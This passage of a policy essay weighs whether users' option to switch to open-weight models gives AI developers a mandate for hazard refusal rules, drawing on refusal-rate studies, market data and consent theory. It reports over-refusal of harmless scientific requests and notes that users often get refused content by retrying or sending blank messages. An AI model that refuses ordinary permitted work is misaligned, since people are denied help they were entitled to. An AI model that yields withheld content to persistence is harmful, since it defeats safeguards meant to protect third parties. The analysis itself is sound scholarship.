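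For seven of the 13 models, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with about 10 points for the January 2024 version. Comparing refused and answered conversations without adjustment would have exaggerated the effect for several models. For Koala, the raw gap was 21 points, but only 3 remained after Kireyev adjusted for the questions, because people who ask risky questions tend to stop early whatever answer they get.

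The conversation logs don't show whether a user who stops typing has switched to another model, searched the web, or given up. Kireyev says explicitly that the method measures the end of a conversation, not the loss of a customer. The two collections also include many enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models are old.

Some users did not leave after a refusal. Among people using GPT-3.5-turbo in the set of riskier conversations, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. Many other users sent an empty message, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just withheld. Hirschman's scheme has no obvious place for these users, who were neither going elsewhere nor trying to persuade OpenAI of anything. A user who can get refused content by persisting has less need of another model.

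### What usage on OpenRouter can show

If refusals drive people to open-weight models, the effect should be easiest to see on the OpenRouter marketplace, where customers can easily switch models. In a student study, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) collected usage and prices from OpenRouter's public pages between late August 2025 and late February 2026. Open models handled 25% of the tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. The three largest providers, Google, xAI and Anthropic, all sell mainly closed models.

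The balance then seems to have shifted quickly. According to Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek took a clear lead. This fits the Mozilla count for August that Hall cited.

The three American companies' share could have fallen without any customers leaving. If total usage grew by more than two thirds between January and June, the companies would have handled more text in June than in January despite their smaller share. That much growth is quite possible, since weekly usage roughly tripled over the six months that Lisk studied. Much of the shift could therefore have come from new customers and new projects that started on open models. Tokens are also a poor way to count people, because one automated program can process more text in a day than thousands of students.

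Price may explain at least part of the change. Open models are far cheaper, and Dawn reports that they were already gaining supporters because closed ones kept getting more expensive. But Lisk found that ordinary price changes moved few customers between open and closed models. He combined each provider's models into products by type, such as flagship or budget. When the price of one product rose by 10%, demand for another product in the same group, open or closed, rose by an estimated 1.3%, compared with less than 0.1% for a product in the other group.

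So customers appear to treat open and closed models as rather different products. The exact figures depend on several assumptions, including how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, although the contrast between the groups held when Lisk varied that assumption. His result also does not rule out price as a cause of the later shift. A customer may ignore a 10% price rise but still choose a model that costs a tenth as much when starting a new project.

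In early June, the United States restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dawn reports that the order was to block non-Americans, and that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it found screening its users too complicated. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Haitham Mengad, the co-founder of an AI music company that had come to rely on Fable, described the episode as a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. He wanted a model that nobody could take away from him, rather than a way round a biology filter.

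These restrictions came at the very end of the period from January to June, so they cannot explain any of the fall that happened in the spring. Even in the June figures, their effect is hard to separate from that of GLM-5.2, which came out at around the same time. The restrictions may have had more effect later, once businesses had time to rebuild their products around other models.

Little of the switching between models can be confidently attributed to hazard rules. A price rise makes a closed model slightly less attractive for every use, whereas a refusal makes it useless for one question but no less useful for others. A few thousand blocked questions that move elsewhere will barely change total usage. To measure them, a researcher would need records of customers sending the same request to another model after a closed model blocked it.

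Customers can start using an open-weight model without giving up the models they already use. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of the active users who gave complete answers used at least two AI platforms, although these were mostly technology enthusiasts. An app's developer could also set it to pass blocked questions to a second model automatically. The app's users would then have an alternative without knowing it, because the developer would have handled the cost and the technical work.

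### Leaving one rule-maker for another

A user who manages to switch to an open-weight model may find that it refuses her too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that posed essentially the same research task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Each model responded to every request five times, and a panel of three other AI models usually judged whether it had refused.

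Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused about 95% of the requests, the highest rate in the test. DeepSeek V3.2, also Chinese and open-weight, refused fewer than 1%, and so did Amazon's Nova Pro, a closed model. A protein designer whom Claude had turned away could have fared worse with Kimi, or could have got her answer from Nova Pro without using an open-weight model.

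The researchers found no clear difference between American and Asian developers, but that comparison included only 16 models, so they could easily have missed a difference. The particular company mattered much more. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, with a wide margin of error. These were older versions of Claude, and Anthropic has since loosened its biology filter considerably. Weidener and colleagues also used every model through a hosted service, so some refusals may have come from filters that a downloaded copy would not have. Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of answers, and a model that doesn't refuse may still give a bad one.

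An open-weight model may also restrict things that the closed model did not. Chinese regulations from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that endangers national unity. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating them in up to 100 separate conversations with each model. When the questions were in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, an older Chinese model, about 60%, while GPT-4o never refused.

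The Chinese models refused less in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between the two languages. The gap between the models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the Chinese models just being less capable or more cautious about everything. Pan and Xu stress that they cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and they used the developers' programming interfaces, so an app or a downloaded copy could behave differently.

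For Hugging Face this hardly mattered, because it wanted help with server logs and had no reason to ask GLM-5.2 about Taiwan. The same goes for a toxicologist who moves only her blocked questions and keeps Claude for everything else. The student with the phone is more exposed, because if she switches to a free Chinese app for her logs and keeps using it for her history essays, she avoids a rule about hacking but becomes subject to rules about politics, and she had no say in either.

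She may not notice the change either, because a false answer is harder to spot than a refusal. DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, since models also invent things when they have seen little about a subject. Decades of censorship have left certain events largely missing from the Chinese text that developers train their models on, and removing the refusals from a downloaded copy won't restore the missing facts.

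## Whether the option to leave can stand in for users' consent

Suppose a toxicologist could take her blocked questions to an open-weight model, but she keeps using Claude and leaves them unasked. She seems to have put up with Anthropic's rule by choice, and perhaps the company then needs no further permission to apply it to her. The argument has four steps:

1. A rule needs a mandate from the people under it only if it binds them whether or not they accept it.
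2. Someone who could leave at reasonable cost, and stays, accepts the rule.
3. Open-weight models make leaving reasonably cheap.
4. So a hazard rule needs no further mandate from users who could leave and stay.

Even if every step of the argument is sound, its conclusion applies only to users who had a real option to leave and stayed. The developer would still need a different justification for the rule's effects on everyone else.

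### Whether a refusal needs permission at all

A developer might reply that it never needed anyone's consent to withhold information. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes a 1976 passage in which the political philosopher defined consenting as giving someone a special right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act. A patient has to consent to surgery because the surgeon otherwise has no right to operate on her. But a company that declines to explain how a toxin works is only withholding its own help, which it was free to do before the user signed up.

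Other parts of a hazard rule do affect things that are normally up to the user. A company may want to read her messages for signs of danger, or forbid her to trick its filter. If she agrees, the company gains a right to monitor her messages, and she may do wrong by evading the filter. So her consent matters more for the monitoring and the ban on evasion than for the refusal.

The mandate problem is largely about refusals, though, because a refusal can decide whether someone's work goes ahead. It isn't obvious that the option to leave justifies that power. A company that owns a holiday island can set a dress code for its restaurant without asking anyone. But if it decided which guests could have medical treatment, many people would want a public body involved, even though every guest was free to take the next boat.

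This makes the first step of the argument doubtful, since whether a rule needs public backing seems to depend partly on what it decides. A defender of exit could answer that the medical rule matters more than the dress code only because a sick guest can't wait for the boat. If another island with its own doctor were a minute's walk away, the two rules would matter about equally little. That answer is fairly persuasive about the guests, but it only works if leaving is very easy.

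### Hume's passenger

The claim that staying amounts to acceptance is much older than AI. In *Of the Original Contract*, the philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared the idea to claiming that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

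Hume's passenger was carried aboard the ship asleep and would drown if he left. Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT chose to start and can stop without comparable harm, so the comparison mostly favours the developer. The passenger's position is closer to that of a doctor whose hospital chose the service before she arrived and allows no other.

Hume's less famous objection is more serious here. He wrote that staying can imply consent only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. People who believed they were born owing allegiance to a king did not consent to his rule by staying in his country. Many users may similarly think of refusals as something all AI models do. Someone who thinks no chatbot will discuss toxins does not consent to Anthropic's rule by continuing to use Claude, even if she could download a model that would answer her.

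Hume's best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A virologist who reads Anthropic's policy, tries some open-weight models and then subscribes to Claude comes close to this. But the rules can change after she subscribes. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter in August 2026 and again in November, so a virologist who studied the filter before subscribing in June had a different one by the end of the year. She may not mind a looser filter, but the company could also have tightened it. Perhaps she agreed in advance to whatever it decided, but such an open-ended agreement is little evidence that she accepts any particular version.

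### When silence counts as consent

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, specified more exactly when people can consent by doing nothing. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and that attendance is compulsory. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have therefore consented, and they now have a duty to come on Tuesday. Simmons gives five conditions for silence to count as consent, and they can also be applied to a user who keeps her subscription.

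| Condition | The board members | The user |
|---|---|---|
| They know that the situation calls for consent | They heard the chairman ask | She may not realise that staying could count as an answer |
| They have a reasonable time to object and know how | The chairman pauses for objections | She can complain or cancel, but nobody has invited her to object to the rule |
| They know when the time for objecting ends | It ends when the chairman moves on | There is no such moment |
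| Objecting is reasonably easy | They only have to speak | Leaving is fairly easy if she has a real exit |
| Objecting does not have terrible consequences | The chairman may be annoyed | They are usually mild, unless her work depends on the service |

The last two conditions rule out cases where a chairman tells objectors to show their disagreement by cutting off an arm. Simmons admits that the boundaries are vague. A board member who is merely nervous about speaking up still consents by keeping quiet.

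Simmons concluded that few citizens have ever consented to their governments in this way, because hardly anyone faces such a clear choice. He then asked whether a state could create one. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens claiming to have done so. Any Athenian who reached adulthood could see how the city was run and, if he disliked it, leave with his property. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought a formal choice like this could turn residence into consent, even if emigrating was unpleasant. Simmons agreed that it could meet the first three conditions but doubted that it could meet the other two, because people often value their home, family and friends above everything else and can't take them along.

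AI users have roughly the opposite problem. Changing chatbots rarely means losing a home or a family, though some of the #Keep4o protesters felt they were losing a companion. Most users lack a clear choice, but a developer could provide one. At sign-up it could describe the rule in plain words, name some alternatives, and give the user a month to decide, with a warning that staying would count as acceptance. Users who could really leave would then have a better choice than Socrates' Athenians did. However, companies are unlikely to want to promote their competitors to new customers.

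An example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz weakens the argument, which companies might make, that new users give express consent when they tick a box to accept the terms of service. As *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* recounts it, a notice tells visitors that everyone who enters a park must follow certain rules. A typical visitor goes in to enjoy the park, not intending to take on a duty to obey them. Ticking a box is more deliberate than walking through a gate, so the terms probably carry more weight than the notice. But a user who ticks it without reading the terms, just to get to the chat window, has hardly considered a rule about virology.

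A user can also approve of a rule without having consented to it. Simmons distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude. Someone who knowingly agrees to a filter has still consented even if he later comes to hate it. But a user who thinks all chatbots should refuse to discuss nerve agents has not thereby authorised Anthropic to do anything. A survey showing that most users liked hazard rules would therefore be good news for developers, but it wouldn't show that users had consented.

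Simmons adds that people can acquire duties without consenting, for instance by accepting benefits. Someone who joins a game of baseball may have to respect the umpire's decisions even if she never agreed to. Perhaps a user who benefits from a service that other people don't abuse owes it to them not to bypass its filter. This may be a better argument for respecting the filter than the argument from consent. But it depends on the benefits she has accepted, so it would work just as well if she had no other model to switch to.

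Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defends a looser idea of tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which doesn't depend on where people live. This would help developers a great deal, since most users never object to a hazard rule. But without further conditions, consent measured by complaints alone can seem to rise when people find a way around the rule. In the earlier example of fifty specialists, complaints fell from 500 to 180 a year because 40 of them had taken their work to an open-weight model.

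### Refusals that come without a reason

Suppose three chemists ask the same harmless question about a pesticide, and a filter blocks all three requests. The first chemist sees a message that a chemical weapons safeguard stopped the answer. The second sees only that the model can't help with this. The third gets a vague, rather poor answer from a weaker model and no notice that a filter was involved.

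The first chemist has something to accept or reject. The second could guess that a rule is involved, but she might instead conclude that the model doesn't know much about pesticides. The third doesn't know that a rule has affected her, so her continued use of the service is no evidence of what she thinks of the rule. She fails Simmons's first condition, because she doesn't understand her situation. T. R. Edward changes the boardroom example so that one member has stopped listening to the chairman. The third chemist is in a weaker position than that member, who at least knows he is at a meeting and could have paid attention.

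Demanding an explanation for every refusal would be too strict. A footballer can accept a referee without agreeing to each penalty in advance, and sometimes without understanding the decision. Similarly, a chemist can accept a filter as a general arrangement if she knows roughly what it covers and that it makes mistakes. But she needs to know that the filter exists, and it helps a lot if she can tell when it has affected a response. Otherwise she can't work out whether the rule hinders her work, and she has no reason to look for another model.

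A developer may have a good reason not to explain precisely why a request failed, because the explanation would show a poisoner which words to change. Saying only that a safeguard was triggered reveals much less, although a patient attacker could still learn something by rephrasing the question until the notice stopped appearing. A developer that relies on its users' consent would probably have to give at least this notice and accept that risk.

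### How many users the argument reaches

Leaving is reasonably easy only for users who have a workable alternative, which limits how many could count as having accepted a hazard rule by staying.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 subscribers and its biology filter wrongly blocks 50 of them. If about 26% of those 50 could realistically leave, as in the earlier illustration, then 13 people have that option. Ten of them take their blocked questions to an open-weight model, and three stay because switching isn't worth the effort. At most, those three have accepted the rule by staying, and only if they understood that they had a choice. The other 37 blocked users stayed because they had no realistic alternative. The remaining 950 subscribers have never run into the filter and may not know about it. Some of them might accept it if asked, but they would give up nothing by doing so.

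Making it easier to leave would not necessarily increase the number of users who consent. If all 50 had an excellent alternative, those who still put up with the filter would have chosen to do so more freely, but there might be only one or two of them. The developer would owe the rest less of an explanation even though they had not consented, because the filter would no longer control whether they got their answers.

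### Exit as protection from power

Some political theorists defend exit for roughly this reason. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices "with impunity and at will", whether or not he ever does. On this account, a foreman dominates even a worker he treats kindly if nobody else in town is hiring.

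Pettit mainly relies on voice to prevent domination. He imagines a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. She isn't dominating him when she refuses to hand it over at once, because she is following his own instructions. Taylor points out that the man would depend less on explaining himself to her if he could switch between many key-keepers. Bad ones would lose customers, and that threat would make the others pay attention to what he wanted.

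Users of a closed model may well want it to refuse a poisoner, but they have not told Anthropic or OpenAI where to draw the line, and the company can move the line whenever it likes. The option to leave limits what the company can do to them with this power. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, describes exit as an easy and effective way to empower people, particularly those without a voice. That could apply to a researcher whose government has no influence over an American AI company, provided she has a real alternative to switch to.

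Taylor says exit fully restrains power only if the law allows people to leave, they can afford to, and the powerful lose something when they do. When a user takes only her blocked questions elsewhere, the loss is too small to make the developer treat its remaining users better. But if the foreman loses enough good workers, his employer may rein him in, which also helps the workers who could never have left.

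So exit from hazard rules mostly protects the people who leave, and they tend to be well equipped already. Taylor discusses a similar objection about workplaces from the business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh. People who fear unemployment and poverty will not leave a bad employer, so Hsieh thinks they need a right to contest decisions from inside the firm. The student who has only a phone, and whose question about server logs was blocked, could make much the same case for a right to contest the block.

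Taylor accepts part of this. He expects that as leaving gets easier, the most vulnerable will at first be worse off, because better-off people leave and stop complaining. Their position improves once they too can leave or credibly threaten to. He therefore wants governments to help them leave, for example by giving them money and better information, and he distrusts direct regulation because officials can abuse their power too. Users of AI models may well be near the low point now, since specialists and companies can switch but many students and hospital staff can't. If so, the argument that the option to leave protects users partly depends on an option many of them don't yet have.

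### Customers as judges

A developer that loses customers over its rules is also in some sense accountable to the market. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) examines how people can restrain powerful organisations without a global democracy, and identifies seven mechanisms already at work. Officials answer to their superiors, and organisations answer to supervising bodies, funders, courts, peers and public opinion. The seventh mechanism is the market, where investors and consumers can withhold their money from a company whose conduct or products they dislike. Activists used it against Nike in the late 1990s, when its contractors ran sweatshops. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the campaign showed how much a boycott could hurt a well-known brand.

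Open-weight models could strengthen the pressure that users put on AI developers by being able to leave, because a researcher who dislikes a biology rule is no longer limited to rivals with similar rules. She can leave without a vote or treaty, which is an advantage when the developer's customers live all over the world.

Grant and Keohane think that shareholders' narrow interest in profit makes them unlikely to object when a firm gains at outsiders' expense. Users who have just typed a question have a similarly narrow interest in getting an answer. In Pasch's arena data, users mostly voted against ethical refusals, even when a moderation tool had flagged the question. A developer that listened only to the market would therefore feel pressure to drop good refusals as well as bad ones. It would also hear most from its highest-paying customers.

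Customers can also punish a company for something it hasn't done. In 1995, Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from dumping the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace claimed the installation contained 5,000 tons of oil, and Shell's reputation suffered badly before Greenpeace admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount. Outsiders would find it even harder to judge whether a virology filter was too strict, since the developer could not safely publish everything it blocked.

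Market accountability has a further problem as a replacement for a mandate. For Grant and Keohane, accountability means that some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge them by it and punish them if they fall short. This presupposes that people generally recognise both the standard and the authority of the organisation being judged. There is no general agreement on how strict a biology filter should be, or on whether Anthropic should decide. Losing customers can make a company use its power more carefully, but it doesn't show that the company was entitled to that power.

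Grant and Keohane's discussion of the World Bank shows that people can easily misunderstand each other about accountability when they have different groups in mind. The bank's officials feel highly accountable because they answer to their superiors and to the states that gave the bank its powers. Critics call it unaccountable because it doesn't answer to the people its projects affect. An AI developer could likewise satisfy its investors and paying customers without answering the toxicologist who asks who put it in charge.

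### Coercion, domination and authority

People who say that users can always go elsewhere may mean that nobody forces them to obey the rule, that nobody has unchecked power over them, or that the developer has a right to make the rule. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others. A police officer can force a driver to stop under a law that voters and courts control. On Pettit's account, this is coercion without domination. A worker whose kind foreman has unchecked power over him is dominated even when nobody is forcing him to do anything.

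A refusal doesn't usually coerce the user. The developer declines to help her but doesn't threaten to leave her worse off than if she had never asked, and this would be true even if open-weight models did not exist. A threat to close her account is closer to coercion if she has built her work around the service, but a good alternative makes that threat much weaker. The option to leave therefore helps only in the less common cases where there was coercion to begin with.

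The option to leave does more to protect users from domination. If several other models can answer a researcher's question, no single developer can decide whether she gets an answer. But this protects only people who can actually switch, and it would disappear if the alternatives did. That is a serious weakness because Pettit wants people's safety from power not to depend on luck.

As Simmons writes in *Political Obligation and Authority*, people commonly think that some governments have more than the power to threaten and punish. They are also thought to have authority, which means their laws are supposed to give people a duty to comply. One test of whether a rule has this kind of authority is whether it still applies when someone goes elsewhere. A legitimate national ban on selling a poison applies in every shop in the country, so a customer who finds a shopkeeper willing to ignore it hasn't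 escaped the law. Anthropic's rule about toxins applies only to Anthropic's service. A toxicologist who asks DeepSeek instead breaks no duty to Anthropic, though she may have other reasons to leave a dangerous question alone.

The option to leave cannot turn one kind of rule into the other. At most, a user who makes an informed choice to stay gives the developer a limited right over her use of its service, such as monitoring her account. The option to leave can, however, reduce the power that seemed to need a mandate, because a developer that cannot decide whether a piece of research goes ahead doesn't need the public authority that such a decision would require.

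### One pharmacy, then ten

Imagine a town with one pharmacy, a day's travel from the next. A clockmaker wants to buy an acid that cleans brass well but could blind someone. The pharmacist refuses, although the sale is legal. He hasn't threatened her, but he has a lot of power over her. He decides whether she can do this part of her work, and he could sell the acid to his friends while refusing her. She may also hesitate to criticise him in public because she buys her heart pills from him. He still has no authority over what she does with acid, so if she finds an old bottle in her father's workshop, his refusal doesn't oblige her to leave it closed. But because so much depends on his decision, the townspeople could reasonably ask for a say in it, or at least for somewhere to appeal.

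Now nine more pharmacies open, and they also refuse to sell the acid. The clockmaker can buy her pills from any of them, so she can criticise the first pharmacist freely, but she still can't get the acid. Taylor's *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) argues that competition restrains market power and can, in the limit, remove it, but these pharmacies aren't competing to sell acid.

Whether anyone dominates her now depends on why all ten pharmacists refuse. If each decided separately, she is unlucky, but no one person controls whether she can have the acid, and any of them might change his mind. If they agreed to refuse, together they have much the same power the first pharmacist had alone. Taylor notes that being able to switch political parties also protects people less when the parties collude. The ten refusals may be good evidence that the acid is dangerous, provided the pharmacists know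 about acids and didn't just copy each other. That evidence would make the rule better supported, but it wouldn't give any of them authority over her. Users who move between Claude and ChatGPT to escape a biology rule are roughly in her position.

Then one of the ten starts selling the acid. The clockmaker buys some there, and the other nine refusals barely matter to her, so it would be strange to insist that those nine pharmacists consult the town before turning her away. The option to leave helps a developer most in this case, because the developer's refusal has become about as important as a shop's decision not to stock something. The clockmaker hasn't consented to the nine refusals, even if she still buys her pills from one of those pharmacies, but she no longer needs their help with the acid.

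The clockmaker now depends on the tenth pharmacist, who is the only seller in town. He could double the price, ask for favours or change his mind. She has the acid, but he has nearly as much power over her supply as the first pharmacist had. Two or three more sellers would largely solve this. It would also help if he gave her the equipment to make the acid herself, and a downloaded model is rather like that equipment. The developer can't take the copy back, although the user will depend on someone to publish a better one later. Even a user who rents access to an open-weight model is safer than the clockmaker, because several companies can host the same model and compete for her business. The clockmaker's neighbours may wish that nobody in town could get the acid, and her freedom to buy it doesn't help them.

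## People who bear the risk and cannot leave

The clockmaker can go to another pharmacy for her acid, but her neighbours can't avoid the risk of having it nearby. Hirschman discussed this kind of problem in his chapter on loyalty. Some organisations produce public goods or public evils, which affect everyone in a community whether or not they belong to the organisation. Hirschman observed that people can stop helping to produce these goods or evils but can't stop consuming them. A parent who moves her daughter to a private school, for example, still lives in a town where the state school educates most of her neighbours. If her departure makes the school worse, she will suffer some of the effects.

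Someone who leaves an organisation that can still affect her wants it to improve, unlike a customer who switches to another soap and no longer cares about the old brand. She may resign in protest and campaign from outside, or she may stay because she fears the organisation would get worse without her. Hirschman thought too many American officials had used that excuse during the Vietnam War, though he allowed that when a government can do enormous harm, it may help to have a few doubters inside.

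The risk of catastrophe is a public evil in this sense. A virologist can escape Anthropic's biology rule by downloading a model, but a virus someone else makes threatens her as much as it threatens a farmer who has never used AI. The farmer is in a weaker position than Hirschman's parent, who could at least threaten to leave, because the farmer has no account to cancel. The developer gets no business from him, so *L* in the earlier game between a specialist and a developer is zero. He can still complain, but only through a newspaper, a campaign or a government that might listen.

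### Two groups with different claims

The mandate problem therefore has two parts, because a developer owes different things to the users its rule restrains and to *third parties*, who don't make the request but would bear the harm if it led to a catastrophe. Restrained users can ask for notice, reasons and a way to contest a mistake. Third parties can ask the developer to be careful about how much risk it creates, and perhaps to give them some say in it.

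A good open-weight alternative helps the restrained users a lot, because they can still get their answers, but it doesn't help the farmer and could leave him worse off if it also answers a poisoner.

If Anthropic scrapped its biology rule, no virologist could complain that an unelected company had blocked her work. That would solve only part of the mandate problem, because the company would still have chosen a level of risk for the farmer without asking him. A stricter rule would also be chosen without him. The virologist bears the risk too, so she can consistently want the filter lifted for her own questions and kept for everyone else's.

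### Who should have a say

In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who should take part in a democratic decision. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), names two leading answers. The *all-affected principle* gives a say to all and only those whom a decision affects, and the *all-subjected principle* gives one to all and only those who are subject to it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the all-affected principle to the Roman law code of Justinian.

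People disagree about what it means to be subject to a decision. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (2020) describes one view, that it means being legally bound. A looser reading would count anyone on whom the decision-maker enforces its rule.

| Person | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| A virologist whose question the filter blocks | Has a say, because the rule hinders her work | Has a say on the looser reading, but probably not on the legal one, since no law imposes the rule |
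| A farmer who has never used an AI model | Has a say if a change in his risk counts as affecting him | Has none |
| A child born next year who dies in an engineered outbreak at the age of ten | The outbreak plainly affects him, but he can't take part in a decision made today | Has none |

The all-subjected principle seems to give the wrong answer here, because it leaves the two people who might die without a say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in its best version and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle. That works fairly well for hazard rules, which can affect someone by blocking them with a filter or by exposing them to a greater risk of infection.

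The child is harder to include. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö argues that leaving out distant future people doesn't breach the all-affected principle, because we can't affect people who live several generations after us. Even if Tännsjö is right, this child will be born too soon for the argument to apply. Someone alive today would have to speak for him, as parents and governments already do on other matters.

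The all-affected principle is hard to apply to risk. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually affect someone's interests, or whether a probable or merely possible effect is enough. If a possible effect is enough, everyone on Earth gets a vote on a decision about pandemic viruses. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that an expansive reading of this kind, which Goodin proposed, is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. A worldwide vote would be absurd for a parish council's decision about parking, but it seems about right, though impossible to organise, for a decision about a virus that can cross every border.

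People's stakes also differ enormously. Angell and Huseby argue that a person's vote should count for more when a decision affects her more. Suppose a biology rule takes each of 50,000 researchers 20 hours of work a year and lowers the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by one in 100,000. If the pandemic would kill one person in a thousand, or 8 million people, the rule lowers each person's yearly risk of death by one in 100 million. For someone with 40 years left to live, each year of the rule then adds about 13 seconds of expected life.

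Each researcher has nearly 6,000 times as much at stake as each outsider. But 8 billion people together gain about 28 million hours, so the public would hold about 97% of the voting weight. If the rule lowered the chance by only one in 10 million, the researchers would hold about 78%. This calculation favors the researchers, since an hour of lost work is rarely as bad as an hour of lost life. Still, nobody could allocate the votes without first settling how much protection the rule gives, and the voters would disagree about that.

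Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, also asks whether being affected for the worse should count differently from being affected for the better. If it should, the outcome might depend on whether a blocked researcher was harmed or only missed a benefit, which people could dispute at length.

Valentini concludes that neither principle suits every case. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, also finds both unsatisfactory, and argues that theorists must settle together who decides, where a decision applies and which issues are on the agenda. This approach helps with hazard rules, which involve several decisions. Users have the best claim to a say in how appeals work and what information refusal messages include, but a far larger group should decide how much pandemic risk to accept.

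### A standard for institutions nobody elected

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) look for a standard of legitimacy that could work without a world electorate. The standard is meant for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, whose rules affect people who never voted for them. They define legitimacy as the right to rule. An institution has this right if it is morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and if other people have reason to follow even the rules they dislike, or at least not to interfere with them.

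They reject three simpler tests as inadequate. Requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Requiring the consent of democratic states is better, but weak states have little choice but to join some institutions, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Giving everyone in the world an equal say would require a global public and a political structure that don't exist.

Their own standard requires more than the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, must provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and must roughly live up to its own goals and procedures. It must also give outsiders the information they need to check its conduct and challenge its aims.

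Applying this standard to Anthropic or OpenAI is a stretch, since the bodies it was developed for need states' consent for their major actions. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, asks whether non-state bodies must meet different requirements, and suggests the answer depends partly on which communities' acceptance a body needs. Keohane has also adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so there is some precedent for applying it in a new setting.

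Private hazard rules have the weakest claim to legitimacy when judged by the consent of democratic states. Parts of these rules come from law and American pressure, but most democratic governments have neither approved nor replaced the rest. Their inaction is weak evidence of consent, as is a user's continued subscription. It still matters that a parliament could overrule the company, and a developer that would hand its rule over to a public body has a stronger claim to legitimacy than one that would fight to keep it.

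The requirement to avoid serious injustice is easier to meet. It covers the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence, and declining to explain a toxin doesn't violate those. Someone might object that a blocked researcher could have cured a dying patient. Buchanan and Keohane, however, warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The warning also applies to anyone who says that Anthropic must protect the world from engineered viruses because governments haven't, though Anthropic's duty not to help a poisoner is much clearer.

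Whether the rule provides a benefit depends on how much danger remains after refused users have tried other models. It also depends on the alternatives, so the developer's claim would weaken if a public regulator could do the job significantly better without excessive disruption. But Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that fails one or two of their substantive criteria could still be legitimate if no workable alternative exists, doing without the institution would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults.

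They don't extend this exception to cases where states haven't consented, though they treat consent as a presumption that other facts could rebut. A developer could reasonably use the same reasoning to claim a temporary right to keep its rule while governments have nothing better, but it would then have to give way once governments had a better one.

Favouritism would damage that claim. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A developer would fail in the same way if it loosened a virology filter for a high-spending drug company but kept it for an unknown university with an equally safe project.

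Developers' record on information is mixed. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from system cards, and outside reviewers of risk reports may learn more. But the company still largely decides what counts as good performance and whose interests matter, and Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to contest those terms too. They suggest borrowing from administrative law, where an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments before adopting it. A developer could do the same before changing a biology filter. Biosecurity groups could comment for the farmer, who will never read the draft.

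Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The comparison is only partly fair, because a developer can't safely publish every detail of a virus filter. They think deeper public discussion can correct the harms of too much transparency, but discussion can't undo the release of details that would help a poisoner. Independent reviewers could examine those details in confidence, although the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

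A developer that met the standard would gain modest legitimacy, in that other people would have some reason not to undermine its rule, for instance by posting ways around the filter. The developer wouldn't need a vote by everyone the rule affects, since Buchanan and Keohane say legitimacy doesn't currently require this even of global institutions.

### Publishing weights decides for everyone too

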